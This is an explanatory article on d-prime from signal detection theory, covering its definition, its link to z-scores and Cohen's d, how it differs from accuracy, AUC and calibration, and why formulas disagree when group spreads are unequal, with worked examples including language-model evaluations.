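# D-prime as a measure of how well scores separate two groups, and why it is not accuracy

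## What does D-prime measure?

D-prime, written d′, measures how far apart the scores of two groups are, in units of the spread within each group. It comes from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s to study how radar receivers and human observers pick a faint signal out of noise. Psychologists still use it in experiments on memory and perception. Researchers also apply it to baggage screeners and medical tests, and now to classifiers and language models.

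### Two groups and a score

Calculating D-prime requires cases of two kinds, such as scans with and without a tumour or fraudulent and legitimate emails. It also requires a procedure, such as a piece of software or a doctor's estimate, that gives each case a number called its score. A higher score means that the case is more likely to have the property in question. Cases with the property form the positive group, and the rest form the negative group. Older papers call these groups "signal" and "noise" because the original cases were radar echoes in static.

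A group's mean is its average score. Its standard deviation measures spread, roughly how far a typical score lies from the mean. When scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about 68% fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two.

Take a classifier whose scores run roughly from 0 to 100. The positive group has a mean of 70, the negative group has a mean of 50, and the standard deviation is 10 in both. Most positive cases then score between 60 and 80, and most negative cases between 40 and 60. D-prime is the difference between the means divided by the common standard deviation:

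d′ = (mean of positive group − mean of negative group) / standard deviation = (70 − 50) / 10 = 2

Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* describes D-prime as a signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of the signal divided by the size of the random variation that hides it. The formula assumes that both groups have the same spread. When they don't, researchers have to choose which spread to divide by, and the choice changes the value.

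d′ has no unit, because the numerator and the denominator are both in points. Multiplying every score by five changes the means to 350 and 250 and the standard deviation to 50, so d′ is still 2. Adding 1,000 to every score doesn't change d′ either, because both means move by the same amount. d′ is therefore useful for comparing two systems that score on unrelated scales, and for quantities that have no natural scale, such as how heavy a weight feels. But d′ is only guaranteed to stay the same when the scale is shifted or stretched. Squeezing the high scores together, for instance, can change d′ because it changes the spacing between scores unevenly.

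### What different values look like

If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, d′ determines their overlap, which is the area under both curves. *Not normal*, a simulation study of effect sizes, gives this area as 2Φ(−|d|/2), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point and d is Cohen's d, psychologists' name for the same ratio when they compare the averages of two groups.

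| d′ | Overlap of the two curves | Share of positives that score above the average negative | Chance that a random positive outscores a random negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 84% | 76% |
| 2 | 32% | 98% | 92% |
| 4 | 5% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

At d′ = 0 the two groups' curves coincide, and the score carries no information about which group a case belongs to. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes an observer with a d′ of 0 as entirely insensitive to the stimulus. At 1 the groups differ on average, but a single score is weak evidence of group membership. A d′ of 2 is large for many purposes, but a histogram pooling equal numbers from both groups would still have a single broad hump. Two humps appear only above 2. By 4 they are easy to see, and a cut halfway between them puts about 2% of each group on the wrong side. A negative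 d′ means that the negative group scores higher on average than the positive group.

### From scores to decisions

Classifying cases by score requires a threshold, the score above which a case counts as positive. The hit rate is the share of the positive group above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the negative group above it. Machine-learning papers usually call these the true-positive rate (or recall) and the false-positive rate. In the running example, a threshold of 60 is one standard deviation below the positive mean and one above the negative mean, so the hit rate is 84% and the false-alarm rate is 16%. A researcher can calculate d′ from those two rates alone by converting them to z-scores.

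The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the groups, again in standard deviations. It measures response bias, the readiness to call things positive. A threshold of 60 has c = 0. A threshold of 50 has c = −1, which is called liberal, and a threshold of 70 has c = 1, which is called conservative.

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a classifier gets right at a given threshold. It also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are positive. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the threshold of 60 gives an accuracy of 84%.

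AUC, or "area under the curve", does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. The curve is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC), which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from one end of the scale to the other. The last column of the table above gives the AUC for each value of d′, which is 0.92 for the running example.

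Calibration is a property of scores that are meant to be read as probabilities. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines a confidence signal as calibrated if predictions with confidence p are correct about p of the time. A forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them.

### The problem that d′ was meant to solve

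The idea that errors carry information about sensitivity is much older than d′. Gustav Fechner, who founded the experimental study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, proposed in 1860 that random noise in the nervous system makes a sensation vary from trial to trial. Wixted's encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory* (2026) illustrates this with a person holding a 20-gram weight in one hand and an 18-gram weight in the other. Over many trials, the lighter weight will occasionally feel heavier, so the person's mistakes reflect what they felt rather than guesses. The more often these mistakes happen, the closer together the two sensations are on average, relative to the noise.

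Most experimenters after Fechner used a cruder model. According to the National Academies' *Detection Sensitivity and Response Bias*, the dominant model until the 1950s held that a stimulus below some fixed sensory limit had no effect. An observer who said yes when nothing was there must therefore be guessing, and experimenters corrected for guesses by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate and dividing the result by one minus the false-alarm rate. The model also predicts that as an observer becomes more willing to say yes, the hit rate rises in a straight line with the false-alarm rate. In experiments, the points instead fell on a bowed curve, which is what two overlapping bell curves produce.

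The replacement came out of military engineering. Deciding whether to drop a depth charge on a possible enemy submarine already involved hits and false alarms, and *Statistical Decision Theory* traces the vocabulary to such wartime needs. Groups at MIT and the University of Michigan then worked out the theory at about the same time. At Michigan's Electronic Defense Group, Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote the mathematical papers on ideal detectors, and Wilson "Spike" Tanner took the ideas into psychology, according to Acoustics Today (2021). John Swets and David Green later built them into a general theory of how people detect sensory stimuli.

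*The theory of signal detectability* (Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, 1954) describes an observer who watches a voltage for a fixed period and has to decide whether it came from noise alone or from a signal plus noise. The best receiver reduces the voltage trace to one number, the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the trace would be with and without a signal. The observer reports a signal when that number exceeds an "operating level". The mathematics does not determine this level, so the observer has to choose it by considering how common signals are and how serious each kind of error is.

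Detection depends on both the quality of the evidence and how much evidence the observer requires before saying yes. Tanner and Swets applied this division to people in *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (1954), which treated spotting a light against a uniform light background as a decision of this kind. Their companion paper, *The human use of information* (1954), reported two experiments in which observers tended toward the behaviour that maximises expected gain. In *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data* (1961), Tanner was more guarded about how closely people resemble an ideal detector. Tanner wrote that few people would expect a human being to compute likelihood ratios perfectly, and that infinitely many models will fit any finite set of data equally well, so new results can eliminate a model but never confirm it.

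Two people can have the same d′ but different accuracy, as shown by an example from Wixted that fits the 70/50 classifier almost exactly. Two people study 25 faces and then see those faces mixed with 25 new ones. Participant A recognises 84% of the studied faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. Participant B recognises 98% of the studied faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones. A is right 84% of the time and B only 74%, but both have a d′ of 2, so A's higher accuracy doesn't mean that A has the better memory. They differ in how familiar a face must feel before they say "old". A behaves like the classifier with its threshold at 60, and B like the same classifier with its threshold at 50.

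The older correction for guessing gives 81% for A and 96% for B, which reverses the ranking given by percent correct. If the signal detection account is right, both measures are picking up a difference in how willing A and B are to say yes. Wixted argues that any measure computed from a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates implies a theory, including percent correct and d′. The conclusion from d′ that A and B are equally good assumes bell curves of equal width, which one pair of rates per person cannot test. The bowed curves from experiments with several thresholds are the reason to take the signal detection account more seriously than the older theory behind the correction for guessing.

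The same confusion arises when the observer is a machine. *GeoContext* (2026) tests whether models that process images and text can tell a correct claim about a photograph's location from a false one. A model that answered no to everything would be right on every false claim without being able to tell places apart, and its overall accuracy would depend on what share of the test's claims were false. *GeoContext* therefore scores the models with d′ and c.

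### What d′ leaves out

d′ is meant to be independent of the threshold, but this also limits what it can tell us. A system in use with d′ = 2 could catch 98% of positives or 50% of them, depending on its threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies this distinction between sensitivity and threshold to language models that must decide when to act. A model scores a hit when it acts and action was called for, and a false alarm when it acts but should have held back. Two models could have the same d′ even if one intervenes constantly and the other hardly ever does.

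D-prime also doesn't depend on the base rate, because it is calculated from each group's mean and spread, regardless of group size. One scenario in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) starts with 100 positive and 100 negative scores from bell curves 1.5 standard deviations apart, then repeats each negative score 99 times. Positives fall from half of all cases to one in a hundred, but d′ stays the same because the mean and spread of the negative group don't change.

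The base rate matters a good deal to anyone who has to use the scores. Landy derives the threshold that an ideal decision-maker would choose, which depends on both the base rate and the costs of errors. In the 70/50 example, if both kinds of error are equally costly, the best threshold is 60 when half of the cases are positive and about 71 when only one in ten is. Costs can have the opposite effect. Bombs are rare in airport screening, which is a reason to set a high threshold, but missing one would be a disaster, so there is also reason to lower it.

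Finally, d′ does not show whether a score is calibrated. In the running example, 88% of the cases that score 70 are positive when the two groups are the same size, but only 45% are when one case in ten is positive, so a score of 70 does not mean a 70% chance of being positive. Adding 20 points to every score would change the percentage of positive cases at a given score but leave d′ at 2.

Another scenario in *Performance metrics in machine learning* has three sets of predictions that rank the cases identically but differ in how extreme the probabilities are. All three have an AUC of 0.825, but they differ on measures of probability quality. Their log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), are stretched copies of one another, so d′ computed on the log-odds is also identical. This matters in medicine because a model can rank patients correctly by risk and still overstate everyone's chance of disease.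 Readers often have no way to check for this. A review cited in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) found that 63% of models came with a measure of how well they separate the groups, and only 36% with any measure of calibration.

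## How is D-prime related to a z-score?

D-prime and the z-score are both distances measured in standard deviations, but the connection is easy to miss because statisticians use the letter z for three things. The first is a standard score, which locates one case within a group, and d′ is an average of standard scores. The second is the inverse-normal transform, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations. Researchers use it to calculate d′ from hit and false-alarm rates. The third is the z statistic of a significance test, which measures the strength of the evidence that two averages differ. Unlike d′, it grows with the number of cases.

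### The standard score

A standard score, usually just called a z-score, is the distance between one case and the mean of a group, in units of that group's standard deviation:

z = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

In the 70/50 example, a case that scores 65 has a z-score of (65 − 50) / 10 = 1.5 relative to the negative group, so it scores higher than about 93% of negatives. Its z-score relative to the positive group is (65 − 70) / 10 = −0.5, so it scores higher than only 31% of positives. A case's z-score therefore depends on which group it is compared with, while d′ is a property of the pair of groups rather than of any single case.

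If every score is standardised on the negative group, d′ is the average z-score of the positive group. Subtracting the negative group's mean of 50 and dividing by its standard deviation of 10 gives the negatives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A positive case that scored 62 then has a z-score of 1.2, and one that scored 78 has 2.8. The average for the whole positive group is (70 − 50) / 10 = 2, which is d′. Landy presents the standard version of signal detection theory on this rescaled axis, where d′ alone replaces the two means and the standard deviation. This works only if the groups have equal spreads.

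A case with a z-score of 2 scores higher than about 98% of the negative group. If d′ is 2, the average positive case scores that high, but individual positives vary a lot. About 95% of them have z-scores between 0 and 4.

Coe (2002), in *It's the Effect Size, Stupid*, applies the same reading to an experiment on whether children learn better in the morning or the afternoon. Nineteen children heard a story at 9am and another nineteen at 3pm, and all answered 20 questions about it. The morning group averaged 15.2 and the afternoon group 17.9, with a standard deviation of 3.3, so the difference was about 0.8 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average afternoon child did better than 79% of the morning group and would have ranked about fourth in it.

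### From two rates to d′

Researchers often cannot standardise the scores because they cannot observe them. A psychologist who diagnoses attention deficit disorder from a behaviour checklist has a number for each child. But in a hearing test, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, only the listener knows how loud each sound seemed. The experimenter has only yes and no answers, which give a hit rate and a false-alarm rate.

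The inverse-normal transform, written Φ⁻¹(p) or z(p), converts those rates back into distances. It reverses Φ, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. Φ(1) is about 0.84, so z(0.84) is about 1. z(0.50) is 0, and z(0.16) is about −1. The transform has no simple formula, so researchers once looked up its values in printed tables. Wixted lists the functions that now compute it: NORM.S.INV in Excel, qnorm in R and norminv in MATLAB.

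Suppose scores in the positive and negative groups follow bell curves with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same standard deviation σ, and the threshold is t. Deriving the formula for d′ then takes four steps.

1. The false-alarm rate F is the share of the negative group above t. A bell curve is symmetrical, so the share above a point equals the share below its mirror image on the other side of the mean. This gives F = Φ((μ₀ − t) / σ).
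2. Applying the inverse transform to both sides gives z(F) = (μ₀ − t) / σ.
3. The same reasoning for the hit rate H gives z(H) = (μ₁ − t) / σ.
4. Subtracting the false-alarm term from the hit term cancels t:

z(H) − z(F) = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ = d′

The threshold cancels because both terms use the same σ. If the standard deviations differed, the threshold would remain, and d′ would change as the observer became more or less willing to say yes.

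Here is the formula applied to the 70/50 example at four thresholds:

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate | z(H) | z(F) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 47.7 points | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| 55 | 93.3% | 30.9% | 62.5 points | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| 60 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 68.3 points | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| 70 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 47.7 points | 0.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 |

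Subtracting the raw rates gives anything from 48 to 68 points for the same classifier. Subtracting their z-scores gives 2 every time.

The z-score transform stretches the ends of the percentage scale. Raising a rate from 50% to 51% adds 0.025 standard deviations to its z-score, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 0.27. Rounding therefore matters most for extreme rates. For example, Wixted's participant B, with a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, strictly has a d′ of 2.05, since a d′ of exactly 2 would require a hit rate of 97.7%. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite z-scores, so researchers have to adjust them before calculating d′.

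In Landy's example, an observer has 47 hits in 60 trials with a signal and 21 false alarms in 60 trials without one, so the hit rate is 0.783 and the false-alarm rate is 0.35. The z-scores of these rates are 0.784 and −0.385, and d′ is their difference, 0.784 − (−0.385) = 1.169. The threshold lies 0.385 standard deviations above the mean score for trials without a signal and 0.784 below the mean for trials with one, so d′ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations.

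### Why some pages reverse the sign

Some teaching pages reverse the order of subtraction in the formula. WISE's *Signal Detection*, part of an online statistics tutorial, gives d′ = z(FA) − z(H), where FA is the false-alarm rate. WISE defines z by the share of the curve above a point, while Φ⁻¹ uses the share below it, so every z-score has the opposite sign. For a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30, WISE's formula gives d′ = 0.524 − (−1.282) ≈ 1.81. The usual formula, z(H) − z(F), gives 1.282 − (−0.524), which is the same value.

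Both versions are correct, but they can't be mixed. The Excel, R and MATLAB functions all use the share below the z-score, so putting their output into the WISE formula gives −1.81. As a quick check, d′ should be positive whenever the hit rate is higher than the false-alarm rate.

Sources also define the criterion c differently. The standard formula is c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2, which makes a liberal threshold negative. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors omit the minus sign, so that negative values mean a reluctance to say yes. Wixted's article follows this reversed convention in its formula and tables, but its text gives the liberal participant B a c of −1. Landy measures c from the negative group's mean instead of the midpoint between the two means. The observer with 47 hits has a c of 0.385 by Landy's definition and −0.20 by the standard one.

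### The z statistic of a significance test

Researchers use a significance test to check whether a difference between averages could easily have arisen by chance. The test statistic is the difference divided by its standard error, which is how much the difference would typically vary if someone repeated the study with new samples. Larger samples shrink the standard error but not the standard deviation, which is the denominator of d′.

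In an example from a Macmillan statistics textbook, 1,000 customers at Starbucks branches that posted calorie counts averaged 232 calories, against 247 in the wider population. Dividing the difference of −15 calories by the standard error of 6.356 gives a z statistic of about −2.4, which is beyond the usual significance threshold of about ±2. Dividing it by the standard deviation of 201 gives −0.07, a tiny difference.

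For two groups of n cases each, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/n). The z statistic is therefore

z = (μ₁ − μ₀) / (σ√(2/n)) = d′ × √(n/2)

where the means are now the averages in the two samples. Holding d′ at 0.2 and changing only the number of cases gives the following results. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the two populations really had the same mean.

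| Cases per group | d′ | z statistic | p-value | Overlap of the two curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 92% |
| 200 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.046 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.000008 | 92% |
| 5,000 | 0.2 | 10.0 | about 10⁻²³ | 92% |

With 5,000 cases per group, chance is no longer a serious explanation for the difference, but the scores are no more useful for telling the groups apart than they were with 50. According to Coe's conversion table, someone who guesses a case's group from its score at this d′ will be right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

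*Effect Sizes*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives a more extreme example. Facebook reduced the number of positive posts in some users' news feeds and counted the emotional words in what those users then wrote. The share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points. With about 310,000 people in the comparison, the t statistic (z calculated with a standard deviation estimated from the data) was −5.63, but the difference was only 0.02 standard deviations. The two curves would overlap by more than 99%. In the experiment on morning and afternoon learning, the difference in standard deviations was about 40 times as large, but the t statistic was only about 2.5 because there were only 38 children.

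A paper that reports a very small p-value for the difference between two groups of scores has therefore not shown that the scores separate the groups well. Readers can often calculate the separation themselves using the conversion in the same chapter, d = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes.

### Cohen's d and Glass's delta

The d in that conversion is Cohen's d, which the CBU statistics Wiki's *EffectSize* page defines with the same formula as d′. Psychologists tend to use Cohen's d when they have measured a score for everyone, and d′ when they have to infer the separation from yes and no answers.

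In practice, researchers calculate Cohen's d with a pooled standard deviation, which combines the spreads within the two groups and gives more weight to the larger group. The standard deviation of all the scores together is different because it also includes the gap between the groups. In the 70/50 example with groups of equal size, this overall standard deviation is about 14, and dividing by it gives 1.4 instead of 2.

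Glass's delta divides the same difference by the standard deviation of the control group alone. *Mean Differences*, a guide to effect sizes, points out that this avoids assuming the two groups have equal spreads. This is useful when a treatment might change the spread as well as the average, such as a new teaching method that helps some pupils a lot and others not at all. If the negative group is the control, Glass's delta is exactly the average z-score of the positive group. All three measures are equal when the two groups have the same spread.

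Different fields use the same ratio but disagree about what counts as a large value. Jacob Cohen called 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and compared 0.8 with the difference in height between 13- and 18-year-old girls. *Effect Sizes* puts the median effect in a large collection of psychology studies at 0.43. In one well-known study, judges seemed to grant less parole as they got hungry. *Effect Sizes* treats that effect, about 2, as too large for hunger to explain, and the order of the cases turned out not to be random. Cohen's labels are a poor guide to whether a classifier is good, because one with a "large" d′ of 0.8 would have an AUC of only 0.71 and, with equal groups, a best possible accuracy of 66%.

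Even people who use these numbers professionally tend to misjudge them. In *Psychology Faculty Overestimate the Magnitude of Cohen's d Effect Sizes*, Schuetze and Yan (2023) asked 261 psychology faculty to match values of d to pictures of overlapping curves. The faculty overestimated d by half a standard deviation, which is more than the median effect in their field.

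## Why do different formulas for D-prime give different answers?

Researchers calculate d′ from the means and standard deviations of the scores, from one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, or from AUC. The three results are equal if both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width. Otherwise they can differ by a factor of two or more, so readers need to know which formula produced each published value before comparing them.

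### Three routes to one number

ASA Standards, which defines acoustics terms, gives the formula from rates, z(H) − z(F), under the name "normal detectability index". It limits the formula to groups with equal variance (the square of the standard deviation).

The route through AUC starts from one random positive case and one random negative case. In the 70/50 example, the positive case scores 20 points higher on average. The variances of the two scores add, so the standard deviation of the difference is √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1 points. The positive case wins whenever the difference is above zero, which happens with probability Φ(20/14.1). In general, AUC = Φ(d′/√2), and turning this around gives

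d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

All three routes give 2 for the 70/50 classifier:

| Route | Calculation | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Means and spread | (70 − 50) / 10 | 2.0 |
| Rates at a threshold of 60 | z(0.841) − z(0.159) = 1 − (−1) | 2.0 |
| AUC | √2 × z(0.921) = 1.414 × 1.414 | 2.0 |

### When the groups have different spreads

Now suppose that the positive group is more variable, perhaps because some fraudulent emails are blatant and others are subtle. Its standard deviation rises to 20, while the negative group's stays at 10. The means are still 70 and 50. Four indices now compete for the name d′, and each gives a different value:

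| Index | How it treats the two spreads | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass's delta | Uses the negative group's standard deviation alone | 20 / 10 | 2.00 |
| d_b | Finds the best achievable accuracy and converts it | 2 × z(0.773) | 1.50 |
| d_e | Averages the two standard deviations | 20 / 15 | 1.33 |
| d_a | Takes their root mean square | 20 / 15.8 | 1.26 |

The root mean square is the square root of the average variance, here √((20² + 10²)/2) = 15.8. It is at least as large as the ordinary average of the two standard deviations, so d_a is never larger than d_e.

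Das and Geisler (2020), in *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures*, define d_b by the overlap of the two groups. They find the highest accuracy any rule could reach with equal numbers of positives and negatives, then find the d′ that would give the same accuracy if the spreads were equal. In this example, the best rule calls a case positive if it scores above 62.4 or below 24.3. The lower cutoff helps because the positive scores are more spread out, so a score of 20 is about twice as likely to come from the positive group as from the negative group. This rule is right 77.3% of the time. The best single cutoff would be equally accurate for two equally wide curves 1.5 standard deviations apart, so d_b is 1.5.

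The formula from rates does worse than any of these, because its answer now depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(H) − z(F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.3% | 84.1% | 0.5 |
| 50 | 84.1% | 50.0% | 1.0 |
| 60 | 69.1% | 15.9% | 1.5 |
| 70 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 2.0 |
| 80 | 30.9% | 0.1% | 2.5 |

When the two groups have unequal spreads, the formula based on hit and false-alarm rates no longer separates sensitivity from caution, which is the main reason to use d′. Two doctors who read the same scans equally well would get d′ values of 1.0 and 2.5 if one used a threshold of 50 and the other used 80. The more cautious doctor would seem far more perceptive.

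### The arguments for d_a and d_b

Simpson and Fitter argued in 1973 that d_a is the best index because it corresponds to performance on a task without a yes/no threshold. In this task, which psychologists call two-alternative forced choice, an observer receives two cases, one from each group, and picks the one with the higher score as the positive. Landy shows that the expected accuracy on this task equals the area under the ROC curve, even when the two groups have different spreads.

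For bell curves of any widths, d_a and the AUC conversion always agree, which follows from the derivation above. With standard deviations of 20 and 10, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²) = 22.4. The means are 20 apart, so AUC is Φ(20/22.4), or 0.814. Converting that back gives √2 × z(0.814) = 1.26, which equals d_a.

Das and Geisler reply that the best way to do the task is to pick the case with the higher likelihood ratio, as an ideal observer would, rather than the higher score. In the example, an ideal observer picks the higher score unless the two scores add up to less than 86.7, in which case it picks the lower one. If the scores are 20 and 50, the case with 20 is more likely to be the positive. Simpson and Fitter's task therefore measures an observer who ignores some of the information in the scores.

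For bell curves along a single scale, d_a ≤ d_e ≤ d_b. When the groups are far apart, d_e approaches d_b, while d_a can be almost 30% too low if one spread is much larger than the other. The gap between the formulas matters most when the means are close. If both groups had a mean of 50, with a standard deviation of 20 for the positive group and 10 for the negative group, d_a and d_e would be 0 and AUC would be 0.5, but d_b would be 0.83. An ideal observer could be right 66% of the time by calling extreme scores positive and middle ones negative.

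Each measure suits different users. A hospital or spam filter that treats a higher score as stronger evidence and applies one cutoff cannot use the fact that very low scores also come mostly from positives. With equal means, its best possible accuracy would be 58%, compared with 66% for the ideal rule, so a d_b of 0.83 would overstate how well it can separate the groups. But for someone who wants to know how much information the scores contain, perhaps to build a better decision rule, a d_a of 0 would wrongly suggest that they contain none. In the 70/50 example with unequal spreads, the choice of rule hardly matters, because a single cutoff at 62.4 is right 77.0% of the time and the ideal rule is right 77.3% of the time.

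d_a is also easier to calculate, which may explain some of its popularity. It requires only two means and two standard deviations. To get d_b from raw data, a researcher has to fit curves to the scores or measure the overlap of two histograms, and Das and Geisler warn that the histogram method gives different answers for different bin widths.

### How to detect unequal spreads

A z-ROC plot shows whether the spreads are equal. It is an ROC curve with both rates converted to z-scores, so each threshold contributes a point with z(F) on the horizontal axis and z(H) on the vertical axis. If both groups follow bell curves, the points lie on a straight line:

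z(H) = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ₁ + (σ₀/σ₁) × z(F)

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the positive group, and μ₀ and σ₀ are those of the negative group. The slope is the ratio of the standard deviations, σ₀/σ₁. In the example, raising the threshold by 10 points moves it by one standard deviation for the negative group but only half of one for the positive group, so z(F) falls by 1 and z(H) by 0.5. The line is z(H) = 1 + 0.5 × z(F). The slope is 1 when the groups have equal spreads and below 1 when the positive group is more variable.

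The line also contains everything needed to calculate the indices. It meets the vertical axis at 1, the difference between the means in units of the positive group's spread. It crosses the horizontal axis at −2, and the distance of 2 is the difference in units of the negative group's spread. For d_a, the formula is

d_a = intercept × √(2 / (1 + slope²)) = 1 × √(2 / 1.25) = 1.26

One hit rate and one false-alarm rate give a single point, and a line of any slope can pass through it. A hit rate of 69.1% with a false-alarm rate of 15.9% could come from two equally wide curves with a d′ of 1.5, or from the example with a d_a of 1.26. Landy explains that the two rates are just enough to determine d′ and the criterion, so they can't also be used to estimate the ratio of the spreads.

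Experimenters get more points by asking for confidence ratings. For example, people might rate from 1 to 5 how sure they are that a face was present. The experimenter first counts only ratings of 5 as a yes, then ratings of 4 and 5, and so on, which gives four pairs of rates from one session. Fitting the line takes some care because chance affects both axes, while ordinary regression assumes it affects only one. *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026) proposes a correction based on how long people take to answer. Getting more points is easier with a classifier, because anyone who has its scores can try every threshold.

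Unequal spreads are common. In *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, Swets (1986) collected z-ROC plots from psychology experiments and from practical fields such as medical imaging and weather forecasting. Straight lines fitted them well, with slopes mostly between 0.5 and 1.5. The slopes were 0.71, 0.74, 0.72 and 0.89 for four people looking for a flash of light, 0.67 and 0.71 for memory for words, and close to 1 for memory for smells. Swets chose plots with enough trials to show their shape clearly, rather than a random sample, but knew of no data that supported another shape. Researchers have since found unequal spreads in language models too.

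If the slope is 0.7 and D-prime is calculated from rates, an experiment that changes only people's willingness to say yes could appear to change their memory or eyesight. Kornbrot compared several ways of analysing two-choice experiments with confidence ratings and found that measures based on the area under the ROC curve were the most consistent.

### Scores that do not follow bell curves

A mean and standard deviation describe a bell curve completely but can describe other shapes badly. In the invented examples below, each group's scores take only two values so that the arithmetic is easy to check. The fourth column gives d_a calculated from the means and standard deviations, and the last column gives the d′ implied by AUC.

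| Shape | Negative group | Positive group | d_a from means | AUC | √2 × z(AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two peaks in each group | Half at 41, half at 59 | Half at 61, half at 79 | 2.22 | 1.00 | Infinite |
| A few very high positives | Half at 45, half at 55 | 90% at 60, 10% at 160 | 0.93 | 1.00 | Infinite |
| A few very low positives | Half at 45, half at 55 | 90% at 80, 10% at 40 | 2.83 | 0.90 | 1.81 |

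The first two classifiers are perfect because every positive case outscores every negative case. A threshold of 60 for the first or 57 for the second would make no mistakes. Both have group means of 70 and 50, as in the running example, yet their d_a values would imply AUCs of only 0.94 and 0.74 if the scores followed bell curves. In the first, two-peaked case, the distance between the peaks increases each group's standard deviation but causes no errors. In the second, the positives at 160 raise the mean but raise the standard deviation even more, so making the best cases easier to recognise can lower d_a.

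The third classifier, by contrast, scores a tenth of the positives below every negative. This limits its AUC to 0.90, but its d_a stays high because the other positives score far above the negatives.

Such disagreements also occur in real evaluations. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, tested methods for detecting whether one language model derives from another. Each method scored 770 pairs of models, of which 98 were related. The study calculated d′ from the means and the root mean square of the spreads, and it reported AUC as well. When every model received plain text without chat formatting, the study's own method, Stemma, and a rival called Model Provenance Testing came out in opposite orders:

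| Method | d_a from means | AUC | √2 × z(AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stemma | 3.05 | 0.965 | 2.56 |
| Model Provenance Testing | 2.71 | 0.988 | 3.19 |

If the scores followed bell curves, the second and fourth columns would match. Stemma's numbers are consistent with a few positives having very low scores, and Model Provenance Testing's numbers are consistent with spreads that exaggerate the overlap. Pooling may explain the second pattern. Zhang and colleagues also split the pairs by whether the original model had been trained to follow instructions. Model Provenance Testing had a d′ of about 3.3 in each half but only 2.7 overall, while its AUC barely changed. This would happen if one half had generally higher scores than the other, because combining the halves would widen the spread of both the positives and the negatives.

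AUC may not give the better ranking here. A false accusation of copying is serious, so Zhang and colleagues also measured the share of related pairs each method caught with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. Stemma caught 90% and Model Provenance Testing caught 82%. d′ happens to give the same ranking, but neither d′ nor AUC is designed to measure performance at such a strict threshold.

### Stretching and bending the scale

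Adding the same number to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, leaves every version of d′ unchanged. But a nonlinear rescaling can change a d′ calculated from means, even if it keeps every case in the same order.

The original 70/50 classifier has a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. If we replace its scores with new ones that double for every 10 points on the old scale, a case that scored 70 gets twice the score of one that scored 60 and four times the score of one that scored 50. The cases stay in the same order, so every old threshold has a new one with the same hits and false alarms. But the high scores are now much more spread out than the low ones, and d_a falls from 2.00 to 1.31. Dividing the difference in means by the negative group's standard deviation alone gives 3.82 instead. Taking the logarithm of the new scores would bring both values back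 to 2.

AUC is 0.921 on both scales because it depends only on which case in each pair scores higher. More generally, Swets notes that no order-preserving change to the scores affects the ROC curve, so d_a calculated from AUC or from a z-ROC line doesn't change either. It describes the bell curves that the scores would follow on a suitable scale, even if the actual scores are skewed. A straight z-ROC line is evidence that such a scale exists, but it doesn't show that the recorded scores are bell-shaped.

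Anyone who calculates d′ from means has to choose a scale for the scores and report it. If a classifier outputs probabilities, for example, d′ can be calculated from the probabilities or from their log-odds. When the score is a physical measurement, such as the concentration of a protein in blood, the size of the gap between the groups may matter, and AUC ignores it. But when the units are an arbitrary result of how someone built the software, there seems to be little reason for d′ to depend on them.

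### Which formula do different fields use?

Researchers who test sound recognition systems on AudioSet, Google's large collection of labelled sound clips from YouTube, often report a d′ calculated as √2 × z(AUC). This d′ contains no information beyond the AUC, but it spreads out AUC values that are close to 1. Raising AUC from 0.97 to 0.98 adds 0.24 to d′, and raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.39.

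When a system is tested on many kinds of sound, d′ also depends on whether you average the AUCs before or after converting them. Suppose a system has an AUC of 0.90 for one sound and 0.99 for another. Converting the average AUC of 0.945 gives a d′ of 2.26, but converting each AUC and then averaging gives 2.55.

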